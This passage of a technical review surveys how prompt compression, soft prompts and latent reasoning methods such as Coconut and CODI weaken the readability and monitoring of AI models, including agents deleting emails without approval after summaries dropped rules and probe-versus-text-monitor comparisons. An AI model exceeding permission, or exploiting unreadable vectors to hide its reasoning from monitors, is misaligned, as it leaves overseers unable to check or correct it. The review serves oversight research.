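Later work has looked for the causes. *UniGist* (2025) attributes the problem to chunk-by-chunk training. Predicting most ordinary text requires little information from before the current chunk, so the model gets little practice in using compressed material. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) found that ICAE's gist tokens often draw on the same parts of the text and leave other parts weakly covered, because each token's attention is calculated independently. This could explain how a whole instruction drops out of an otherwise well-preserved prompt.

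Better training helps at moderate compression. Deng and colleagues added a training task in which the model reconstructs the text, and they gave more weight to tokens that depend on earlier context. These changes raised the exact recall score from 40.6 to 62.1 at fourfold compression, but only from 11.9 to about 13 at 32-fold.

*LatentPress* (2026) lists six failures that appear as compression increases. Anyone reading the output would notice five of them, such as blank answers and endless repetition. The sixth is a well-formed answer with the wrong fact in it, which a text monitor could catch only by checking the answer against the source.

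### When the log holds the original prompt

Suppose an operator's log contains the instruction "ask before deleting anything", but the compressed version the model uses has lost it. A monitor that reads the log will wrongly treat the instruction as part of the model's input. The most direct measurements of this problem come from prompt compression methods other than gist tokens.

Another way to compress a prompt is to delete some of its entries from the key-value cache. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five such methods on two open models. Their prompts combined a task instruction with a rule against revealing the prompt. When the rule came first, the models followed the task instruction almost normally even at high compression, but soon began to break the rule as compression increased. When the rule came last, the models got worse at following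 the task instruction instead. The methods had kept a much larger share of one instruction's entries than of the other's. A log would show both instructions in full and none of the deletions.

Agents more often shorten their history by writing a summary and continuing from it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its history was summarised. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of those sessions, and in 28 of the 30 the summary had omitted the constraint. Across the wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found the same link across seven models. The models broke a rule in 38% of cases when the summary had omitted it, and never when the summary had kept it.

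Stronger models also lose instructions when they summarise their context. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a piece of software under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary lost about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. Yet for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, summarising more often made no measurable difference to task scores. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the prompt. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

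These results show that a compressor can preserve a task but drop the limits on it. They don't show how often gist tokens would do this, since gist tokens aren't text and are trained differently. A missing rule would also be harder to catch in a gist token, because a monitor can compare a text summary with the original but can't read a gist token.

If the log contains both the original rule and the agent's commands, a monitor can still see that the agent deleted emails without permission, whatever the model's compressed copy contained. In such cases compression makes violations more likely but doesn't hide them. The log gives false assurance when someone takes a rule's presence in it as evidence that the model is following the rule. This danger is greatest for rules whose violation can't be seen in any single action, such as an instruction to ignore an applicant's sex.

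### When only the vectors exist

If nobody kept the source text, a monitor may have no rule to check against. Sometimes no source text ever existed, as with a *continuous prompt*, also called a soft prompt. This is a series of vectors that a developer trains directly on examples of a task and places in front of the model's input, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The vectors have the same number of dimensions as the model's token vectors, so an obvious way to read them is to find the nearest token to each one.

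*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such a reading reveals the task. The study used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification tasks, including sorting film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic. It also used 62 target texts unrelated to these tasks, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text.

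For every combination of task and target text, they trained a continuous prompt to perform the task well while staying close to the vectors of the target text. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length with no target. They repeated the training with three random seeds and measured accuracy and the overlap between the tokens nearest the prompt and the target text.

| Task | Accuracy with no target | Accuracy with unrelated target | Overlap with target text |
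|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

On average, the nearest tokens were a 94% match for the unrelated text, and accuracy fell by less than 2% in relative terms. With one prompt, the model sorted news stories correctly 89% of the time, though the prompt's nearest tokens were, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, the model rated film reviews, though the prompt's nearest tokens formed a line of computer code.

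The effect was weaker for very short prompts. With four vectors, the researchers could not get close to the target text without losing accuracy, but with 14 or more they nearly always could. The effect was stronger in larger models, with the relative loss of accuracy falling from 1.2% in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. When Khashabi and colleagues tried target texts that correctly described the task, the prompts lost about 1.6% of their accuracy, much the same as prompts with unrelated targets. So a plausible reading of a prompt is no evidence that the prompt does what the reading describes.

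This happens partly because each token is the nearest one for a whole region of the vector space, which contains infinitely many points. A reader who looks up the nearest token gets the same result for every point in that region, but a deep network can respond to those points very differently. Khashabi and colleagues warn that harmless-looking readings could give customers "a false sense of security" about a prompt that discriminates against a minority.

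The experiment shows that a developer can find misleading prompts, but not that ordinary training produces them. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), the nearest tokens to an ordinary continuous prompt are gibberish, and a model given those tokens instead loses all the benefit of the trained prompt. Such gibberish is useless to a monitor but unlikely to reassure anyone.

### Asking the model what a prompt means

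A more promising approach, called InSPEcT, uses the model itself to describe a continuous prompt in words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, run the model on the prompt and copy the activations from one layer. They then run the model again on a list of task descriptions that ends in blank placeholders, and insert the copied activations there. If the model treats them as another task description, it continues by writing that description out.

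On two Llama models, the method often produced accurate descriptions, some of which named every category in the task. Descriptions improved as the continuous prompts became better at their tasks. Ramati and colleagues also trained prompts on a dataset of sentence pairs in which certain words tend to occur with certain answers, and used the method to ask which features the prompts relied on. These words, which a correct task description would have left out, appeared in the descriptions, and prompts whose descriptions contained them gave more biased predictions. The researchers left the question-type task out of their results because both its accuracy and its descriptions were poor.

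In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained continuous prompts for thousands of tasks and paired each prompt with a text description. They then trained a copy of the same Llama model to produce the description from the prompt's vectors. On new classification tasks, this model's output contained 80% of the correct category names, while InSPEcT recovered none.

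A more demanding test used the descriptions as prompts on a wider range of tasks, because a description that captures what a prompt does should itself work as a prompt. The translator's descriptions reached 32% of the continuous prompts' performance, and InSPEcT's reached 13%. About 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, compared with 47% of InSPEcT's. Only a quarter of the translator's descriptions matched or beat the true task description.

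These readings usually contain real information, but some are fluent and wrong. Given a prompt for rating film reviews on a five-point scale, the translator described a task of sorting messages into invitations, calls for retweets and other information, and a reader could not tell from the wording that this was a mistake. Kongsomjit and colleagues also point out that they trained the translator only on descriptions of *what* each task is, not *how* a prompt solves it. If a prompt ranks job applicants unfairly, the translator might correctly report that the task is to rank applicants but miss the unfairness. Each translator also works only for the model it was trained on. General-purpose translators of activations face similar problems.

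### Checks on compressed prompts

Keeping the source text is the simplest safeguard, and it takes almost no storage. A 26-token instruction takes up about 100 bytes as text, while a single gist token in LLaMA-7B takes up about a million. An auditor with the text and the compressor can also compress the text again and check whether the result matches the vectors in use, apart from small numerical differences. A match confirms that the vectors came from that text, but the compression may still have lost some of the instructions.

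To keep an instruction in force, the developer has to leave it uncompressed in the model's own input. In Chen's experiments on summaries, pinning the original wording of the rules added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%, although it failed in some other cases. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to pick out constraints and attach them to the summary, which raised retention from 17% to over 90%. For cache deletion, Chen and colleagues either protected chosen words or removed an equal share of each instruction. Both changes improved the balance between following the task and keeping the rule in every combination they tried, though some of the gains were close to zero. These remedies should also work for gist tokens, since a developer can compress the background material and leave the rules as text.

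A developer can also compare the model's behaviour with the full prompt and with the compressed one, even if nobody can read the vectors. Mu and colleagues found that the gist model's answer was identical to the full-prompt model's in nearly half of cases for familiar instructions and in about 10% for human-written ones. Different wording need not mean worse behaviour, so checking for identical answers raises too many false alarms to be useful alone. Average task scores can miss real problems, as Salle and colleagues showed with the lost anti-cheating rules.

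The most informative check takes one instruction at a time and puts the model in a situation where following it and ignoring it lead to different actions. Because a model may behave well without being told to, Wang and colleagues correct for what it would have done anyway. Let *c*₀ be the rate of compliance without the rule, *c*₁ the rate when the rule is restated after compression, and *c* the rate when the model has only the compressed version. The share of the rule's effect that survives is

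(*c* − *c*₀) / (*c*₁ − *c*₀).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asks before deleting files 60% of the time without the rule, 95% with the rule restated and 70% with the compressed prompt. Restating the rule adds 35 percentage points, while the compressed prompt adds only 10, so it keeps about 29% of the rule's effect, even though 70% may look tolerable.

Such a test has to account for errors other than missing instructions. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) lists several, including a strict rule that becomes vague, a "not" that disappears and a requirement that the compressor invents. A scenario that detects a missing rule may not detect a weakened one. The method also covers only the instructions and situations that the developer thinks to test.

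Probes might eventually check each request for information lost in compression as it arrives. *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise when compressed tokens had lost information that a question needed, before the model began to answer. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. That is good enough to choose doubtful cases to rerun with the full text, but too weak to certify that a particular safety instruction is still present in the compressed tokens.

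## Coconut: reasoning steps kept as vectors

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", takes the reasoning that leads to an answer out of the readable text, much as a gist token does with instructions. Hao and colleagues developed it at Meta and published it in December 2024. Many later experiments on continuous thoughts use it or a close successor.

### How Coconut works

In language mode, Coconut writes tokens like any other language model. In latent mode, it skips choosing a token and feeds the top-layer vector back in as the next input, called a continuous thought. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, and a second marker switches it back. Hao and colleagues tried letting a small classifier decide when to end latent mode, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well.

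A model trained on text has never received its own top-layer vectors as input, so Coconut introduces them in stages. The training data are problems with written solutions, which the model first learns to write in full. In the next stage, one or two continuous thoughts replace the first written step. Each later stage replaces one more step, until only the answer is left as text. At every stage, training rewards the model for predicting the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to preserve the step it replaced as long as it helps with what follows. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained a model on the full set of thoughts from the start, it solved 14.4% of arithmetic problems, fewer than a model that answered immediately.

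*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives an example from a Coconut model based on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The problem is to find how long Carmen spends solving 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. A written solution would be 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The model reads the question in language mode, goes through six thoughts in latent mode, then returns to language mode and writes "70". For each vector, the table shows some of the ten tokens that the logit lens ranks as most likely.

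| Vector | Tokens on the logit lens's list |
|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 3, 10 |
| Thought 2 | 30 |
| Thought 3 | "whereas", "plus" |
| Thought 4 | 5, 8 |
| Thought 5 | 40 |
| Thought 6 | 30 |
| Vector computed from thought 6 | 70 |

Someone who has the vectors and knows what to look for can find the whole written solution in them. A text monitor receives only the question and the number 70. If the model had multiplied 5 by 8 incorrectly, the text would show a wrong answer but not where the mistake occurred.

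### Accuracy, and the claim of parallel search

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles state relations between invented categories, such as "every lempus is a yumpus", and ask which category something belongs to. ProsQA has more dead ends than ProntoQA and was meant to require planning. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens generated, counting each continuous thought as one token.

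| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9%, 25.0 tokens | 98.8%, 92.5 tokens | 77.5%, 49.4 tokens |
| Coconut | 34.1%, 8.2 tokens | 99.8%, 9.0 tokens | 97.0%, 14.2 tokens |
| Coconut's training stages, but no thoughts | 21.6%, 2.3 tokens | 99.9%, 3.0 tokens | 95.5%, 8.2 tokens |
| Immediate answer | 16.5%, 2.2 tokens | 93.8%, 3.0 tokens | 76.7%, 8.2 tokens |

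Coconut did worse than written reasoning on arithmetic but far better on ProsQA, where it used less than a third of the tokens. Hao and colleagues argue that it did better on ProsQA because one vector can hold several possible next steps. A model that writes its reasoning has to commit to one category at a time and can reach a dead end, whereas a model that reasons in vectors could keep several options and drop the bad ones later.

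Hao and colleagues switched the model back to language mode early and looked at the probabilities it gave for the next category. In one puzzle, four categories could follow "Alex". After one thought, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. Hao and colleagues compare this to a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. But an ordinary model also spreads probability over several tokens before it picks one, so the spread may only reflect uncertainty rather than a search.

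The third row of the table is harder to reconcile with their explanation. A model that went through the same training stages but used no thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA. The thoughts therefore account for about 1.5 of the 19.5 points by which Coconut beat written reasoning, and the training accounts for the rest. On arithmetic, the thoughts added 12.5 points.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) offers a theory of why Coconut is strong on puzzles and weak on arithmetic. When a model writes "30", the next pass starts from the standard vector for "30", which removes any small error in the vector that produced it. A continuous thought carries the error into the next pass, so errors can accumulate over many steps. According to the theory, continuous thoughts are also better for search because they commit less to any single option. That claim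 relies on the ProsQA score, which the training stages mostly explain.

### CODI and SIM-CoT

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour on an easier version of the task. As the teacher, the model learns to write out the solution and the answer. As the student, it gets only the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. Training also pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at the token just before the answer, such as the colon in "The answer is:". By then the teacher's activations reflect the whole written solution, and the student must reach a similar state without writing it. Training minimises

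α × (teacher's prediction error) + β × (student's prediction error) + γ × (distance between their activations),

where the developer chooses the weights α, β and γ. Shen and colleagues removed the last step from the teacher's solutions, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from that step and its activations would reflect less of the reasoning.

With GPT-2, CODI solved 43.7% of the GSM8k problems, against 44.1% for written reasoning. With Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, CODI solved 55.6%, against 61.6% for written reasoning. The small gap on GPT-2 suggests that accumulating errors are not a serious obstacle in problems this short.

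CODI's training doesn't specify what any single thought should contain. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes training unstable. When they raised the number of thoughts in Coconut to five, accuracy collapsed to 12.5%. The thoughts had become nearly identical, and the logit lens showed mostly numbers for them, with almost no operators such as +. They therefore train a second model, a decoder, alongside the first. The decoder receives one thought and must write the corresponding solution step. Gradients from its errors flow back into the thought, which pushes each thought to encode its own step. On GPT-2, this raised Coconut's GSM8k accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, above the 42.7% that Wei and colleagues measured for written reasoning. It also added 3.0 points to CODI's accuracy on a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

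The developer can discard the decoder after training, so SIM-CoT runs as fast as Coconut. An overseer would have reason to keep it, since it translates each thought into a readable step. Wei and colleagues suggest using it to diagnose errors. But training only ensures that the decoder can recover the expected step from a thought, not that the model relies on that step for its answer. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) applies step-by-step supervision to a model that runs its layers repeatedly and works on all the steps in parallel. In the main version, the model's own output layer has to produce the written steps from the vectors, so reading them doesn't require a separate decoder.

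### Whether the answers depend on the thoughts

An overseer who wants to read continuous thoughts should first find out whether they affect the answer. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, then cut their reasoning short by inserting the end marker after zero to five of the six thoughts. In one problem, Baldur fetches 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres. With no thoughts or one, the model answered 85. With two it gave the correct answer, 55, but with three it gave 165, and it needed at least four to settle on 55.

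Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that on the arithmetic problems, the GPT-2 version of Coconut needed on average 69% of its thoughts to reach a stable answer, and CODI needed 54%. On the two sets of logic puzzles, neither needed more than 4%. The models that reasoned in text needed 99% of their written steps on arithmetic, and 47% and 98% on the two sets of puzzles.

They also trained models that could answer immediately, reason in text or reason in thoughts, so that all three modes learned from the same data. On the puzzles, Coconut did no better with thoughts than when it answered immediately, and CODI's accuracies in those two modes were within 0.4 points of each other. In a similar arithmetic comparison, a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B scored 41.6% with thoughts and 36.7% without. At least 12% of its correct answers depended on the thoughts, by the same calculation that Bürger and colleagues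 used for the thyroid records.

Several groups altered the thoughts instead of cutting them short:

- Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed them from Coconut models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.
- Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, worked with models of seven to eight billion parameters and gave each one the thoughts it had produced for a different question.
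- Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models with up to four billion parameters.

| Task | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Remove all thoughts (Rizvi-Martel and colleagues) | Accuracy falls by at most 1 point |
| General knowledge | Swap thoughts between questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy moves by at most 3.4 points, and 8–23% of answers change |
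| General knowledge | Swap written reasoning between questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy falls by 19–50 points, and 53–75% of answers change |
| Common sense | Set one thought to zero (Li and colleagues) | Mostly under 10% of answers change |
| School arithmetic | Set one thought to zero (Li and colleagues) | In several models, 10–20% of answers or more change |

The swapping experiment probably understates how much models can use continuous thoughts. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on ProntoQA, which models can solve without using the thoughts, so training did little to teach the models to use them. Setting a single thought to zero can also understate the thoughts' importance, because the other thoughts may contain the same information. The difference between the arithmetic and common-sense results is more informative than either result alone, since Li and colleagues treated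 both tasks the same way.

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), Chang, Bai and colleagues tested models of up to eight billion parameters. Removing every thought changed 10.7% of answers, while small edits to an early thought, calculated to favour a particular answer, changed 21.5% or 24.1%, depending on the method. The content of a thought may therefore affect a model's answers even if most of them stay the same when the thoughts are removed. Because the edits were designed to have an effect, they don't show how much the thoughts influence answers in normal use.

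Chang and colleagues also moved the full set of thoughts from one problem to another. They concluded that this transfers a reasoning plan, because the model shifted towards the first problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% when they moved written reasoning. But the transplanted thoughts changed only 2.5% of final answers, compared with 95% for transplanted text, so if the thoughts contain a plan, the model seldom follows it.

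### Models trained on vectors from the start

Nearly all these models learned to write before they learned to use continuous thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that this earlier training matters. In GPT-2 trained with Coconut's stages, the final answer was the top category in the logit lens from the start of latent mode. The model had apparently solved the puzzle while reading it and then copied the answer from thought to thought. In a model that reasoned in text, the correct next category ranked first in the early steps and the answer ranked first only at the end, as expected.

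Rizvi-Martel and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens. These models relied heavily on their thoughts. Removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model and from 91.2% to 34.1% in a twelve-layer, GPT-2-sized model. The logit lens also showed the pattern Hao and colleagues had described, in which the correct next category had the highest probability but wrong neighbouring categories kept substantial probability.

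Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers, which makes it harder to keep several options open. They tested this by feeding equal blends of several tokens to Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Its predictions stayed spread out at the start of pretraining but narrowed at the last layer as pretraining went on. If they are right, the findings that continuous thoughts do little may not apply to models trained on such thoughts from the beginning.

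Other training methods may also produce parallel reasoning. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) describes a model whose vectors spread their evidence over three or four solution paths on average. The test used arithmetic problems with several valid solutions, so it may show only that the model follows different routes to the same answer, not that it searches among rival answers.

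### What the thoughts contain

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read the thoughts on arithmetic problems, because the thoughts matter there. They had up to ten correct written solutions for each problem. A program worked backwards from the answer to check whether the numbers in a solution appeared among the ten most likely tokens for the thoughts, and whether each result came after the numbers it depended on. The check ignored signs such as "+", which the thoughts rarely encode.

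In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the program found a complete solution for 65% of correctly answered problems, and for 93% when it could also take the starting numbers from the question. For the other three models, it found one for only 8–17% without the question's numbers and 65–71% with them. Those models mostly store intermediate results, such as the 30 and 40 in Carmen's problem, rather than the numbers used to calculate them.

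With ten tokens listed per vector, a solution could match by coincidence. To measure how often this happens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even with five tries per problem, they found one only 2–8% of the time, so chance does not explain the matches with correct solutions. Among wrongly answered problems, the program found a correct solution in 24–36%, usually alongside a stronger trace of an incorrect one.

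This method needs a known solution, which an overseer usually won't have. In a second experiment, they guessed which calculation each thought represented and tested the guess by changing a number in the question. For example, if a thought seems to hold 10 × 3 = 30, changing the 3 to a 4 should turn its leading number into 40. They made three changes for each step on 460 suitable problems. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they verified a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when at least one of the three changes to each step had to give the expected result, and for 67% when all three did. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower.

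The method works worst when the answer is wrong, which is when an overseer would most want to read the reasoning. A failed reading is still a useful sign that the answer may be wrong, but not a reliable one, because the method also fails on many correct answers. In the Coconut model based on Llama 3.2 1B, the rate of verified chains was up to 49 points lower than in the GPT-2 version.

The logit lens can show that a number is present, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by patching, which means overwriting an activation with one from a different run and checking whether the answer changes. In a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B, the third and fifth of six thoughts held the two intermediate results of three-step problems. Overwriting either thought with an average from problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, while using an average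 from problems with different results lowered it. When researchers overwrote the fifth thought, the model also gave the answer implied by the inserted number more often than when they inserted a random vector. *Scratchpad Thinking*, a separate study of CODI, also found that thoughts had different functions, with even-numbered steps storing numbers and odd-numbered steps calculating with them.

This structure breaks down on longer problems. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on a task that starts with the first number in a list, then repeatedly multiplies the result by the next number, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by 50. For the list 7, 3, 4, the intermediate result is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22. The next step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39 as the answer.

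In two-step calculations, the intermediate result was readable in all six thoughts. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer from drawing on the thoughts and their markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The last number in the list passed directly from the question to the answer, not through the thoughts. With three steps, both intermediate results still appeared. With four or more, only the last one or two did, so the thoughts no longer recorded the whole calculation, even though the model had been trained on solutions with every step written out.

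They attribute this to shortcuts in the task. For example, multiplying by 10 and then dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so most of the information from earlier steps is lost. If the divisor is prime, multiplying by anything except a multiple of it preserves all the earlier information. With prime divisors, accuracy dropped and the readable intermediate results weakened or disappeared. So an overseer who can read thoughts on short problems can't assume that the same method will recover a longer calculation.

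Even with a good translation of every thought, someone who read them in order could still misunderstand how the model reached its answer. Li and colleagues measured how changing one step affected later ones. In written reasoning, the effect passed mostly from each step to the next. In Coconut and CODI, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early thought to the last.

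### Two mistakes in judging the answer alone

A person who sees only the final answer can make opposite mistakes, depending on the task. On arithmetic, they can mistake the text for a record of the work, although the intermediate results that affect the answer never appear in it. A text monitor cannot detect an error or a choice that shows only in those steps.

On logic puzzles, and probably on questions of common sense and general knowledge, the unreadable vectors don't necessarily conceal a long deliberation. Most answers stay the same when the vectors are removed or replaced with the wrong ones. The model does most of its work while it reads the question, in activations that a text monitor couldn't read in an ordinary transformer either. Coconut therefore hides little more on these tasks than a model that answers immediately, but it still lacks the readable steps of a model that writes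 out its reasoning, which would often have influenced the answer.

Better training or harder problems could move the line between these tasks. The models in these experiments had at most eight billion parameters, and the most detailed readings come from models with about one billion or fewer. The models used five or six thoughts on most tasks, and most had learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think this may be why the thoughts are so readable, and warn that the logit lens may fail on models that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining. Such training can also make a model depend far more on its thoughts, as it did for the puzzle models trained from scratch, but those models were tiny and their vectors were still partly readable.

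## Text monitors and probes compared on the same models

A monitor can sometimes detect a problem from a model's answer, or the activations behind it, without following the model's reasoning. Moving the reasoning into vectors could therefore weaken a monitor a lot or very little. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured this effect using one small model that had learned to reason in different ways. They tested how well text monitors and probes could tell when the model had relied on a hint.

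### How the test worked

The experiment used four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One answers directly, one writes its reasoning first, and two, trained with CODI and SIM-CoT, reason in six continuous thoughts. The written reasoning is a series of bare equations on arithmetic problems and roughly two short statements of fact on multiple-choice commonsense questions.

The researchers put each question to the model twice, once unchanged and once with an added hint such as "I think the answer is 18". They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. A monitor is given only the run with the hint, so it has to infer what the model would have answered without it.

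The hint always gave the correct answer, so a matching answer could mean that the model copied the hint or that it solved the problem. With wrong hints, anyone could detect reliance by checking whether the answer matched the hint, because the models would rarely have reached a given wrong answer on their own. This was a problem in Li and colleagues' study of hints from an authority, where a rule based only on the final answer classified all 22 test cases correctly, as did their monitor.

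The two models with continuous thoughts at first did badly on arithmetic problems that included hints. CODI's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions to use hints, until each gave the hinted answer at least 93% of the time. Accuracy without hints barely changed. The researchers saved copies during training to compare monitors on models that relied on hints at different rates.

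They tested four kinds of monitor:

- A simple rule flags every answer that matches the hint.
- A prompted reader, the language model Qwen3-14B, judges whether the written reasoning justifies the answer.
- Fine-tuned readers are language models that learned from labelled examples to recognise reliance. They see the question, the hint and the model's text, in some cases with a translation of its continuous thoughts.
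- Probes learned from the same kind of labels, but use the model's activations at the answer.

### Why text helps more in arithmetic

When the model relied on a hint, its answer conflicted with the last computed step of its written arithmetic in 79% of cases, compared with 4% when it did not rely on the hint. For example, it worked out 20 − 4 = 16 and 16/20 × 100 = 80, then answered 60.

On commonsense questions, the corresponding figures were 26% and 7%. One model wrote that people usually use a comforter in the bedroom, then chose "living room". Such slips were less common because a model can find a plausible fact to support almost any option, but it is hard to write equations that lead to a particular number without solving the problem. The commonsense figure is also cruder, because it counts only cases where the chosen option never appears in the reasoning. It leaves out cases where the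 option appears but the reasoning supports another.

These percentages nearly account for the prompted reader's scores. For a monitor with only yes-or-no outputs, AUROC equals the average of the share of reliant cases it flags and the share of other cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flagged every contradiction and nothing else would score about (0.79 + 0.96)/2 = 0.88 in arithmetic and (0.26 + 0.93)/2 = 0.60 on commonsense questions. The prompted reader scored about 0.88 and 0.67.

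To check that missing contradictions were the problem, Ferreira and colleagues created a mismatch between reasoning and answer in every commonsense case where the model had relied on the hint. They did this by replacing the reasoning with text from a random other question. The fine-tuned reader's average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The reader could use mismatches when they were present, so its low score came largely from poor coverage. But its AUROC was still well below 1.0 with a mismatch in every reliant case, which suggests that its catch rate was limited too.

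### What translations of the vectors added

The table gives AUROC for the fine-tuned readers and the probes, averaged over the saved copies of each model. "New" questions come from datasets the monitors had not trained on. For arithmetic, this is another set of problems, and for general commonsense, it is a set of questions about social situations. The scores on familiar questions are the published scores on new questions minus the published change, so rounding may shift them by 0.01.

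| Model | Monitor | Arithmetic | New arithmetic | Commonsense | New commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Reader of answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answer | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reader of reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Reader of answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
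| CODI | Reader with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Reader of answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Reader with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Reader with decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The logit lens gave the reader the ten most likely tokens for each thought. In arithmetic, these lists often contained numbers from the calculation, and they raised the reader's score from 0.81 to 0.89 for both CODI and SIM-CoT, close to the 0.92 for written reasoning. The lists did not improve the score on commonsense questions, where CODI's were full of words such as "typically", "especially" and "generally".

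SIM-CoT's own decoder helped less, and adding its output raised the reader's score in arithmetic by only about 0.02. One problem was to find how much a shopper saves on two tubs of ice cream, each reduced from $13 to $11, and four discounted packets of milk. The decoder turned the first thought into 2 × 2 = 4, the saving on the ice cream, and the other five into 4 × 0.5 = 2, the saving on the milk. It never produced the final addition, 4 + 2 = 6. For another problem, about newspaper deliveries, its equations were mostly wrong and had little to do with the question, although the model's answer was correct.

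On commonsense questions, the decoder kept producing sentences with a single pattern, "People ...". For a question about where the United States keeps its strategic gold reserve, the decoded thoughts were all close variants of "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". The decoder produced the same sentences for a question about finding a snake on a mountain.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that models of this kind barely need the thoughts on such questions, so there may have been little to translate. The decoder may also have had too little training, with about 7,600 commonsense examples compared with 385,000 in arithmetic. Either way, sentences about holiday houses are so obviously irrelevant that they are unlikely to reassure anyone. The neat but incorrect equations are more dangerous because an overseer could mistake them for the calculation behind the answer.

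### What the probes detected

On arithmetic, the probes scored 0.90 or 0.91 for every version of the model, so removing the written reasoning barely affected their scores. On familiar commonsense questions, the probes beat the text monitors for every version except SIM-CoT, where the two scored about the same.

Most of the useful signal was in the activations at the answer itself. When Ferreira and colleagues restricted the monitors to the reasoning, probes did better than text monitors on the continuous thoughts in arithmetic, but text monitors mostly did better on the written equations. Both generally scored lower on commonsense problems.

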